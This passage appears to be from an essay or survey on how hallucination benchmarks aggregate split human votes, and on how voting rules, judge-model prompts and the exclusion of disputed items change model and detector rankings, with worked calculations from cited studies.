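In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate useful hallucinations from harmful ones. They gave six models 100 open-ended science tasks, such as designing a transport system that uses quantum levitation to reduce congestion. Two judge models scored each short answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. "Defective hallucinations" were answers with factual errors, contradictions or other serious faults.

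The first definition doesn't require a hallucination. An original, valuable and workable proposal qualifies even if every statement in it is true, so the label identifies good ideas. The second definition is also too broad. One "defective" answer to the levitation task recommended working with local governments on regulations and planning, which is off topic but not obviously false.

The results are still informative about the supposed trade-off. When Yang and colleagues stopped telling the models to be feasible and logically rigorous, the "intelligent" share rose and the "defective" share fell in all six models. When they lowered the temperature instead, both shares fell in all five models that allowed it. For GPT-4o, the changes were:

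| Change | "Intelligent" | "Defective" |
|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 9.6% to 18.6% | 1.3% to 0.5% |
| Lower temperature | 9.6% to 7.1% | 1.3% to 0.6% |

So the same model on the same tasks can show a trade-off or an improvement on both measures, depending on what the researchers change.

People reviewed 600 answers from one of the ten fields and confirmed 85.4% of the judges' "intelligent" labels and 95.7% of the "defective" ones. The judges reportedly found 87.4% of the answers that reviewers considered intelligent, but the published shares imply about 97%. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the reviewers agreed with one another. Experts could easily disagree about whether an idea deserves a 3 or a 4 for originality, and that one-point difference can determine whether the idea counts as an intelligent hallucination.

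Counting the amount of invention separately from errors avoids some of these problems. *VOPE* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that write stories about pictures. After a model wrote a story, it was asked whether each object it had mentioned was in the picture. An object that wasn't there counted as a hallucination only if the model answered that it was. Changing the method for selecting words in one model, Qwen2.5-VL, raised the share of objects it treated as invented from 16.2% to 37.5%. The hallucination rate among objects it treated as real barely changed, from 7.5% to 7.1%.

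However, a model's later answer doesn't reliably show what it was doing when it wrote the story. Of the objects that Qwen2.5-VL treated as invented, 36–41% were in the picture.

The measured hallucination rate for stories depends heavily on which objects count as hallucinations. Long and colleagues found that, for objects GPT-4o treated as real, its hallucination rate was 8.4% in captions and 10.8% in stories. An older measure, which counts every mentioned object that is not in the picture as a hallucination, gives about 12% for captions and 31% for stories when calculated from the same results. The rate is higher for stories mostly because they contained more objects that GPT-4o correctly recognised as invented.

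## How split votes change scores and rankings

The rule that benchmark builders use to turn raters' votes into a score can change the score even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 40% of all the people who might rate the clock feature would call Le Goff's remark a hallucination. The builders ask only a few of them, so the published label depends on who those people are, how many there are and how the builders combine their answers.

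### From opinions to a label

Let *p* be the share of the rater population who would call an item a hallucination. If the builders choose an odd number *n* of raters at random, and the raters answer independently, a majority calls the item a hallucination with probability

$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three raters and *p* = 0.4, this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. Other rules give very different results for the same opinions:

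| Rule | Average hallucination score at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| All three raters must object | 6.4% |
| Majority of five | 31.7% |
| Majority of three | 35.2% |
| Mean share of raters who object | 40.0% |
| Any one of three is enough | 78.4% |

If 40% of raters would object to a response, adding raters moves the majority vote further from that figure. A majority objects about 15% of the time with 25 raters, and only about 2% of the time with 101. A larger panel more reliably identifies the more common view, but a majority label still omits the size of the minority.

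Panels with an even number of raters also need a rule for ties. Two raters would split over Le Goff's remark 48% of the time, so the chance of a hallucination label is 64% if ties count as hallucinations and 16% if they don't.

Established benchmarks use several of these rules. HaluEval takes the majority vote of three raters, while Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three raters marked some of the same words. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two datasets that use different rules, although both belong to TRUE, a collection that converts older summarisation data to a common yes/no format. In SummEval, three experts grade each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with its source, and the summary counts as hallucinated if any grade is below 5. In QAGS-C, a sentence counts as hallucinated only if at least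 two of three experts reject it. If one expert in ten would object to a one-sentence summary, it would be counted as hallucinated 27.1% of the time under the SummEval rule and 2.8% under the QAGS-C rule.

QAGS-C is stricter on longer summaries, because one rejected sentence gets the whole summary labeled a hallucination. With three sentences at *p* = 0.4, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.648³, or 72.8%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) also takes majority votes on sentences and then gives the whole answer its strictest label, which it describes as standard practice in faithfulness evaluation.

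This practice would be harsh on fiction. A story with ten disputed details at *p* = 0.4 would escape a hallucination label only 1.3% of the time, although most people would accept every detail. (This assumes independent votes on each detail. Raters who consistently accept invention would let more stories through.)

### How two models can change places

Suppose two models each produce 100 outputs. Model A makes 10 clear errors that every rater would mark, and 30 of its other outputs are disputed at *p* = 0.4. Model B makes 18 clear errors and has only 5 disputed outputs. A might be a model that writes vivid stories, while B invents less but gets more facts wrong. Their expected hallucination rates are:

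| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must object | 11.92% | 18.32% | A |
| Majority of five | 19.52% | 19.59% | A |
| Majority of three | 20.56% | 19.76% | B |
| Mean share | 22.00% | 20.00% | B |
| Any one of three | 33.52% | 21.92% | B |

If *q* is the chance that a disputed output receives a hallucination label, A scores worse when

$$10 + 30q > 18 + 5q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.32$$

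A majority of three gives *q* = 0.352, and a majority of five gives 0.317, so adding two raters per item reverses the models' expected ranking. If both models had the same number of disputed outputs at the same *p*, *q* would affect their scores equally and B would always score worse. The voting rule therefore affects this ranking because one model has more disputed outputs than the other, which seems likely when models differ in how freely they invent.

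The expected gaps under the two majority rules are tiny, though, and a real panel could easily rank A and B in either order. If three new raters judged each output, A would score worse just over half the time, B would score worse about a third of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time.

The results are less predictable if the same three people rate everything. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 40% of the population objects to all the disputed outputs and the other 60% to none. If at least two of the three raters are strict, A scores 40% and B 23%. Otherwise, A scores 10% and B 18%. The long-run averages are still 20.56% and 19.76%, but any single benchmark would put A either 17 points above B or 8 points below it. Real raters are less uniform than this, but Chew and colleagues found lasting differences between raters, which suggests that the problem could occur in practice.

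### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *FaithBench* how much a model's rank can depend on how borderline cases are treated. They collected summaries of the same news and reference passages from ten models, all now old, and chose passages where popular hallucination detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans and explained their choices. Most summaries were labelled by three people, and the rest by two.

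The annotators could choose from three main labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage or adds something neither supported nor true.
- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so that the answer may depend on whom you ask.
- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or welcome it.

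For each summary, Bao and colleagues kept the most severe label that any annotator had given to any span, a method they call worst-pooling. The labels, from most to least severe, were "unwanted", "questionable" and "benign", and a summary with no marked spans was "consistent". Worst-pooling combines the two strict rules described above, because one annotator's objection to one phrase decides the label.

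Agreement fell as the labels became harder to tell apart. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for consistent versus unwanted summaries, 0.679 when benign summaries joined the consistent group, and 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate third category. (A later version of the paper instead gives 0.679 for three separate categories: consistent, benign and unwanted.) The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero, so these figures presumably reflect the discussion and would overstate independent agreement.

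The table shows hallucination rates for six of the ten models, with their ranks among all ten in brackets. A lower rank number means fewer hallucinations.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34% (1) | 52.46% (1) | 65.57% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.26% (2) | 54.10% (2) | 62.30% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.54% (3) | 55.74% (3) | 67.21% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.18% (4) | 62.30% (5) | 83.61% (7) |
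| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.46% (5) | 59.02% (4) | 65.57% (2) |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.93% (7) | 73.77% (7) | 78.69% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth to seventh, mostly because of its benign hallucinations, which were the worst fault in 21.31% of its summaries, compared with 6.56% of Gemini's. Someone who wants strict summaries has good reason to count them, but a reader who likes helpful background may not. This disagreement is about what the score should measure, so it would remain even if every annotator applied the labels identically.

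Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages correspond to 61 summaries per model, although Bao and colleagues describe a benchmark of 66 passages and 660 summaries. With 61 summaries, each one accounts for 1.64 percentage points, which is the whole gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude in the first column. Claude's larger shift depends less on any single summary, since 21 of its summaries had questionable or benign content as their worst fault.

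The result also held in the expanded version that Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) published, which had 750 summaries. Claude tied for third at 48.00% when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and ranked seventh at 82.67% when all three kinds did.

All these figures come from hard cases, so we can't conclude that Claude hallucinated in half of its ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that even the ranking may not hold for a normal sample. "Benign" also doesn't mean the same as invention that the prompt permits. Neither world knowledge nor logic supports Marie Curie's ring, so under these definitions it would be an unwanted hallucination in a summary of a biography. In a story the user asked for, none of the labels would really fit.

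### How often real rankings move

Many labels can change without affecting a ranking, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two experts and two ordinary online workers compared each pair of answers from six models. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the online workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. Ranking the models by either group's labels still gave the same order.

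Jha then calculated how much of this stability was luck. Switching groups moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and one neighbouring pair was only 0.8 points apart. That pair had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model moved 28% of the time. Longer rankings are more vulnerable because the models are closer together:

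| Models in the ranking | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

The figures for 10 and 20 models are based on the assumption that win rates are evenly spaced across the same range and that each model shifts independently. They also include any change in order, even a swap between twelfth and thirteenth place. They suggest that different raters would change some positions in a long ranking, but they are not evidence that the leader would change.

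The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so Jha tried several tie-breaking rules across all 10,461 comparisons. Depending on the rule, the share of comparisons with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Most rules left the ranking unchanged, but one hypothetical rule changed the rank of four of the six models.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of a ranking by removing some raters and recalculating it. They argue that majority voting is unstable whenever a single vote decides at least one item, because losing that voter can reverse the label. This claim is too strong as stated, since a model that leads by 20 points won't lose its place over one item. Their explanation of the proof adds the missing condition that the gaps between models must be small.

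On MT-Bench, a test of general chatbot answers, raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and majority voting gave less stable rankings than two methods that estimate each rater's reliability. But on QAGS, where raters judged whether summaries were supported by their sources, the ranking never changed under any method. QAGS is the closest of the datasets tested to a hallucination benchmark, and this result counts against the idea that split votes routinely overturn rankings. It is limited evidence, though, because the QAGS data compared only two systems.

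Neither study focused on creative prompts, where disagreement may be more uneven between models. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of this. Its automated evaluators scored 32 models and agreed less about the models they rated more highly (a rank correlation of −0.513). The top-ranked model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had an agreement score of 0.615, compared with an average of about 0.81 for the eight basic models near the bottom. These evaluators were language models, so human raters might not show the same pattern. If they did, changing the voting rule could affect the best models' scores the most.

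More labels could help, but studies differ on how to spend a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible, even with fewer items. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a second rating per item reveals very little about a lasting split between annotators.

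Recent simulations suggest that more raters are needed per item when the analysis accounts for individual raters' habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another when the researchers tracked each rater's behavior across items. Hallucination benchmarks with three raters per item have far fewer than either dataset called for.

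### The ceiling on detectors

Split opinions also limit how well a detector can score. Suppose the builders compare a detector's answer about Le Goff's remark with a randomly chosen rater's. If 40% of raters would call the remark a hallucination, the detector's best answer is no, which will match the rater's answer 60% of the time on average. A better detector can't improve on this, because it can't predict which rater the builders will choose.

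For a yes/no label, the lowest possible error on item *i* is

$$e_i = \min(p_i,\ 1 - p_i)$$

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, average the minority's share of the votes over all items to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. If raters agree completely on 80 of 100 items and split 60–40 on the other 20, the highest possible accuracy is 80% + 20% × 0.6 = 92%.

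A detector can score higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other, although people often treat that rate as the maximum. Two random raters would agree about Le Goff's remark only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The detector scores 60% because it can always give the majority label, while a rater is sometimes in the minority.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives a measured example from political science. On 140 pairs of statements that people had judged more than once, two judgments of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. No automated scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgments, and the scorer under test, JEV, matched 80.1%. JEV agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, but fell seven points short of the maximum.

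A ceiling estimated from a small panel is usually too high. Ushio and colleagues proved that estimating *p* from a few labels understates the unavoidable error on average. For example, when *p* = 0.4, the unavoidable error is 40%. Three raters are unanimous 28% of the time, which gives an estimated error of zero, and split two to one the other 72%, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is therefore 0.72 × 1/3 = 24%. The pairs in *JEV versus LLMs* had about two and a half judgments each, so the ceiling for new judgments is probably below 87.1%.

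Careless labels have the opposite effect because they make clear items look disputed. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied emotion labels from about 3.4 raters per text, similar to the number in many hallucination datasets. Estimates of the unavoidable error from the same labels ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the method. The only claim that held up in all of the paper's checks was that at least about a third of a typical classifier's error was unavoidable. Claims that a hallucination detector is close to perfect should allow for similar uncertainty when they are based on three votes per item.

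The ceiling also depends on what the detector has to match. If the gold label for Le Goff's remark is a majority vote, a detector that always answers no is right 64.8% of the time with three raters, 68.3% with five, and about 98% with 101. Adding raters raises its score even though the detector and people's opinions stay the same.

The rule for combining annotators' votes can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose the detectors differ only on disputed items that each annotator has a 40% chance of flagging (*p* = 0.4). One detector always flags these items and the other never does. If the label is set by a majority of three annotators, the detector that never flags them is right on 64.8% of these items and the other on 35.2%. If one objection out of three is enough, the detector that always flags them is right on 78.4% and the other on 21.6%.

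Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect on TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. They replaced 15% of the final labels with labels from randomly chosen dissenting raters and rescored the same detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy, final labels | Accuracy, with dissenting labels |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| Judge model | 74.9% | 72.4% |
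| Judge model with examples | 73.8% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Judge model with an optimised prompt | 71.8% | 69.9% |

SelfCheckGPT falls from first to fourth under the dissenting labels. The differences between detectors are small, and part of the change may come from how the cut-offs were set. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model give scores rather than yes/no answers, and Chen and colleagues chose each cut-off to suit the test labels, so different labels could have changed the cut-offs as well as the accuracy. The dissenting labels were also a deliberate stress test, and some were probably mistakes.

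Having people review disputed labels can also change detector scores. Atasoy and colleagues took the cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label didn't all agree, and had two people relabel them. The hallucination rate rose from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.17% on QAGS-C. On QAGS-C, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.66% to 96.17% and GPT-5 Mini's from 85.96% to 90.21%, so Gemini's lead grew from 1.7 points to about 6.

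The new labels aren't clearly better, because the procedure favoured the models. The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the final label was decided by a vote that counted the original label, the two reviewers' labels and those of the two models being tested. On SummEval, the reviewers checked only 100 of the 242 conflicts, and the rest were assumed to be similar.

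A detector's score can also depend on whether it has to match a single label or the spread of annotators' opinions. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of judge models that marked hallucinated text in answers about images. The committee beat the individual judges at predicting what share of annotators would mark each character. When the score depended only on which characters were marked, individual judges remained competitive on several types of error, including inventions. Averaging several judges produces a finer range of probabilities, which helps only if the benchmark keeps the range of human answers.

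Ruiz and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested models on TikTok posts. On questions where people mostly agreed, the largest model in each family was best or nearly so. On disputed questions, where they compared the models' answers with the full distribution of human labels, the medium-sized Gemma model matched or beat the largest Gemma model on most measures. The disputed questions also covered different subjects, so disagreement may not be the only reason for the change in ranking.

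Forcing annotators to pick one label per item can therefore lead to choosing a worse detector. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that the usual methods ranked best performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable label.

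### What leaving items out does to a score

A benchmark's builders could remove disputed items. In the earlier example, this would leave model A with 10 errors in 70 outputs, or 14.3%, and model B with 18 in 95, or 18.9%. A now has the lower error rate, although B has the lower rate when the score is the mean share of raters who object. The new score may be useful, but it measures errors only among the outputs that raters agree on, rather than all 100.

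Excluding disputed outputs also means the models are compared on different prompts, unless the builders remove a prompt for both models whenever either output is disputed. That would make the comparison fairer, but if one model's outputs were often disputed, those disputes would largely determine which prompts the other model was tested on.

Small panels can't reliably identify disputed items. Suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of calling an output a hallucination. If a benchmark keeps only items with unanimous votes, 28% of these items will survive, and more than three quarters of the survivors will be labeled "not a hallucination". The filter therefore removes most of the disagreement, and the remaining items make it look as if raters agree that the outputs are fine.

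*PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, uses a milder form of exclusion. It produced answers and summaries that were meant to contain hallucinations, then kept an item only if at least two of three annotators recognised one. This removed 171 of 4,000 question-answering items and 83 of 4,000 summaries. The rule makes sense for checking that an intended error is present. In a benchmark of stories, however, it could remove many more items, and those would include many of the inventions people disagree about.

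Removing disputed items also makes detectors look better. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of clear items and 60% of disputed ones, and a fifth of the benchmark is disputed. Its accuracy is 88% on the full benchmark and 95% without the disputed items. FaithBench makes detectors look worse, because its builders chose cases that were difficult for detectors. The best detector in the first version had a balanced accuracy of 57.65%, where guessing gives 50%. With either kind of selection, a detector's score doesn't measure how often it will be right in ordinary use.

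Leaving out creative prompts altogether, as *HalluHard* in effect does, avoids many disputes but changes the mix of tasks. If a share *w* of the prompts is creative, a model's overall hallucination rate is

$$R = w\,H_{\text{creative}} + (1 - w)\,H_{\text{factual}}$$

Suppose model C has a rate of 10% on factual prompts and 40% on creative ones, while model D has rates of 15% and 20%:

| Creative share of prompts | Model C | Model D |
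|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

C's rate rises from 10% to 25% even though its behaviour hasn't changed, and the two models swap ranks once creative prompts make up more than a fifth of the total.

Differences between prompts can be larger than differences between models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests involving nonexistent things, such as fictional software packages. The request was more than twice as good a predictor of hallucination as the model was. Changing how a request was framed shifted the hallucination rate by up to 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). These were coding tasks with fairly clear errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to fiction. With creative prompts, the rate would also depend on how the raters and the voting rule treated invention.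 In the example above, C's 40% might consist almost entirely of inventions that most users would accept, but readers couldn't tell if the benchmark published only the overall rate.

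## How automated judges settle disputed cases

Large benchmarks have too many claims to show each one to a panel, so a judge model often supplies the label. Even if five raters would split three to two over Le Goff's remark, the judge model returns a single answer. The benchmark therefore has no record of the disagreement, and its published score looks the same as if everyone had agreed.

The judge's answer depends on the definition of hallucination in its instructions, how the model interprets that definition and, to some extent, chance.

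### Unsupported or false

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the definition matters. They took 300 questions from three public collections of factual questions, one of them *TruthfulQA*, and had three small open models answer each one. Every question comes with a short reference answer, R. They then compared two rules for labelling the 900 answers:

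$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{for some claim } c,\ R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{for some claim } c,\ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } c \text{ is a specific detail that is false}$$

The symbol ⊨ means "supports", and a value of 1 means "hallucination". Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if R doesn't support everything in it. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if it contradicts R or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name or a date.

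The rules give different results when a correct answer adds something true, as with the election year in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. Asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a model replied that it was Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference answer is just "Melbourne", so the reply is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271 (kappa 0.808). Seven judge models then labelled the 900 answers with a prompt for each rule. A longer version of the factual-correctness prompt brought no consistent improvement. The table shows each judge's kappa with the first annotator on the answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

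| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306, 0.240, 0.021 | 0.779, 0.766, 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530, 0.498, 0.194 | 0.756, 0.770, 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536, 0.592, 0.389 | 0.655, 0.686, 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712, 0.740, 0.693 | 0.764, 0.764, 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567, 0.463, 0.378 | 0.591, 0.623, 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313, 0.376, 0.213 | 0.483, 0.607, 0.428 |
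| Llama-3-8B | 0.370, 0.227, 0.278 | 0.303, 0.470, 0.218 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 Mistral answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had accepted, so their agreement was close to chance (kappa = 0.021). GPT-5.4 was mostly following the prompt, which defined a hallucination as any claim the reference doesn't support and ruled out outside knowledge. Many answers failed that test because a one-word reference can't support a paragraph.

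With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 54% of the same Mistral answers, presumably because it interpreted "not supported" more loosely, though Valjakka and colleagues didn't identify the cause. The same prompt produced hallucination rates of 99% and 54% for the same text, so a judge's published prompt doesn't fully specify the definition it will apply.

The published error counts imply that all four commercial judges ranked the three answering models in the same order under both prompts, with Gemma hallucinating least and Mistral most. Detector scores would depend more on whose labels are used. A detector that matched the annotator on every Mistral answer would score only 52% against GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels.

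The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a step-by-step decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a long version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the other, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini:

| Prompt | Short | Long, with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

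Changing the definition raised kappa by at least 0.3 in either format. The extra structure barely improved agreement with the annotator for the factual-correctness prompt and reduced it for the faithfulness prompt.

They also tested whether true statements added to the core answer were causing the false positives. They took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without rewriting a word. Two deletions went wrong, which left 138 pairs. GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Shortening changed the verdict from "hallucination" to "acceptable" on 45 answers and from "acceptable" to "hallucination" on four. The additions therefore caused much of the problem, but something else caused the remaining false positives.

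Some judges still performed poorly with a clearer definition. Llama-3-8B passed all six simple test cases for the factual-correctness prompt but missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in the Mistral answers. Agreement also fell as answers grew longer. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, a length that stories usually far exceed.

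The study covers only English factual questions with short references, and it counts a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the annotator. If the annotator had applied the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4's strict labels would probably have looked good and Claude's lenient ones worse. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of their 300 shared answers, but the main comparison uses only one annotator's labels, so a judge can be marked wrong for agreeing with the other. Scoring judges against every label that raters consider reasonable would avoid this.

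### Both rules applied to the clock feature and the gravity answer

Valjakka and colleagues didn't test stories or suppositions, so the next table is an inference from their two rules. For the clock feature, the reference is the user's request. For the gravity question, the reference is assumed to be a short answer such as "Some could, with more effort".

| Claim | Faithfulness rule | Factual-correctness rule |
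|---|---|---|
| Mayor's ban | hallucination | probably a hallucination |
| Paris time | hallucination | acceptable |
| Ten-hour day | hallucination | hallucination |
| Le Goff's remark | hallucination | hallucination |
| Twice the lift | hallucination | acceptable |
| 41% faster | hallucination | depends on the air |
| Starling study | hallucination | hallucination |

Under the changed definition that helped so much with factual questions, Paris time and the claim about lift no longer count as hallucinations, and the 41% may not either. The change does little for the mayor, because neither rule accounts for the user's request for a made-up village. The mayor's entry is marked "probably" because a judge that searches for Sainte-Orelle and finds nothing could call the claim false or decide that it isn't a factual claim.

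Both rules label whole answers, so one bad claim is enough to fail an answer. The clock feature fails under both because of the ten-hour day, even if the judge doesn't count the mayor and Le Goff as errors. The gravity answer fails under both because of the starling study. If the model had left the study out, the answer would still fail the faithfulness rule, but whether it passed the other rule would depend on the 41% figure. A judge model has to use one assumption about the air, and a yes/no label doesn't show which.

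Deleting additions more than halved the false positives on factual answers, but there is no equivalent for stories. Removing everything the user hadn't specified would reduce the clock feature to a single sentence about a village that bans clocks.

### What judge prompts permit

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* takes its prompt, including the instruction not to add "speculative or imagined details", from Coze Loop, an open-source evaluation tool from ByteDance, so other teams may well be using the same prompt. The prompt also requires a hallucination-free answer to contain only verifiable facts that the context directly supports, and it ranks a short factual response above a longer one with unsupported claims. Under these rules, nearly every sentence of the clock feature fails, as does most of the gravity answer, even though the user asked for speculation.

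The researchers used this prompt to test how well several judges reproduced HaluEval's labels. They measured this with macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels and has a maximum of 100. GPT 5.6 scored 87.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.0. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 88.7 at first and 99.6 after the researchers trained it on HaluEval examples and altered copies with the opposite label.

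The trained judge's score of 99.6 may reflect an ability to recognise the way ChatGPT writes wrong answers. The prompt has a slot for supporting context, so the items probably come from the machine-made part of HaluEval, where the label records whether ChatGPT had been told to write a wrong answer. If a team trained a judge this way on majority votes about stories, a high score would mean that it had learned the majority's view of fiction, and it would apply that view to every new story.

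In *TailorMind*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a more permissive prompt. Their system writes personalised posts for Chinese social media platforms, where a ban on imagined details would make little sense. They instruct the judge to distinguish "Creative Expression" from "Factual Fabrication". The judge should count it as a hallucination if a post contradicts established facts, invents past events or research findings, or makes up quotations or testimonials. It should accept predictions, opinions, and claims that it can't verify but that seem reasonable, such as a report that the footballer Lionel Messi would like to own a club.

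This comes closer to how many people would judge the gravity answer. The claims about lift and speed could pass as speculation, but the starling study is an invented research finding. The prompt works less well for the clock feature. Its list of acceptable content includes the phrase "Creative Expression" but not fiction, and the mayor's ban is literally an invented past event. The judge could still accept the feature under the rule about doubt, because the claim that a small French village banned clocks in 2009 is unverifiable and not wildly unreasonable.

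Le Goff's remark raises the same conflict. The prompt forbids made-up quotations like this one, but a judge that can't trace it might give it the benefit of the doubt, as with Messi. The starling study could pass for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues give the judge web search, which should help, but failing to find a study doesn't prove that nobody did it. A lenient rule for unverifiable claims therefore lets convincing fakes pass along with harmless invention.

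The two prompts would probably give opposite labels to a post speculating about next season's champions. Both labels would appear in a results table under the heading "hallucination".

### When people see a model's reasons

Benchmark builders can have people review the items on which a judge and the original label disagree. Atasoy and colleagues did this in their study of news summaries, with two of the paper's authors as the reviewers. The reviewers applied their own definitions of hallucination and saw the original label, the models' reasons, and any phrase a model had flagged as hallucinated.

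The published percentages can be turned back into counts for the 141 disputed summaries:

| Models that flagged a hallucination | Summaries | Final label "hallucination" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 43 |
| One | 57 | 51 |
| Neither | 40 | 13 |

When at least one model had flagged a phrase, the final label was "hallucination" in 94 of 101 cases. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the models catch subtle errors that human annotators overlook. That is plausible for summaries, because reviewers can check the exact words the models flagged against the article, and a tired rater can easily miss a wrong detail in a text of more than 350 words. The reviewers also did not simply defer to the models. When both models flagged nothing in a summary, the final label was still "hallucination" in about a third of cases.

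The same counts are also consistent with the models' objections having swayed the review. In 34 cases, one model flagged a phrase while the other model and the original label both treated the summary as clean. The final label agreed with the model that objected in 29 of them. The pattern is more striking on SummEval, where a clean label means that all three experts gave full marks. The review overturned 56 of the 61 clean labels that at least one model had challenged.

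Three experts could all have missed the same error that often, because a model had picked these cases from 1,600 summaries. But the reviewers may also have adopted the models' stricter standard after reading the reasons. The models' prompt defined a hallucination as information the article doesn't support, and the experts may have been more forgiving of a loose paraphrase. Atasoy and colleagues write that the reasons and marked phrases "can meaningfully influence adjudicators' decisions".

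Both explanations are probably partly right, and this study can't separate them because every reviewer saw the reasons. A better test would give some reviewers only the article and summary, and show others a reason the researchers knew to be wrong. If reviewers accepted the wrong reasons nearly as often as the right ones, persuasion would be the better explanation. The tie-breaking vote also favoured the models, because it counted their own labels.

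On creative prompts, a judge's explanation can be true and still mislead. Suppose a judge flags the remark attributed to Le Goff and explains that no record of it exists. A rater who already knew this but thought the prompt allowed the quotation might still feel pressure to change the label. If the rater did so, agreement would rise even though nobody had settled whether the user wanted invented quotations.

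### Asking the same judge again

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same case. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each check summaries against their source articles three times, with the same prompt and settings. Agreement between a model's runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Some of the summaries came from the set that Maynez and colleagues labelled.

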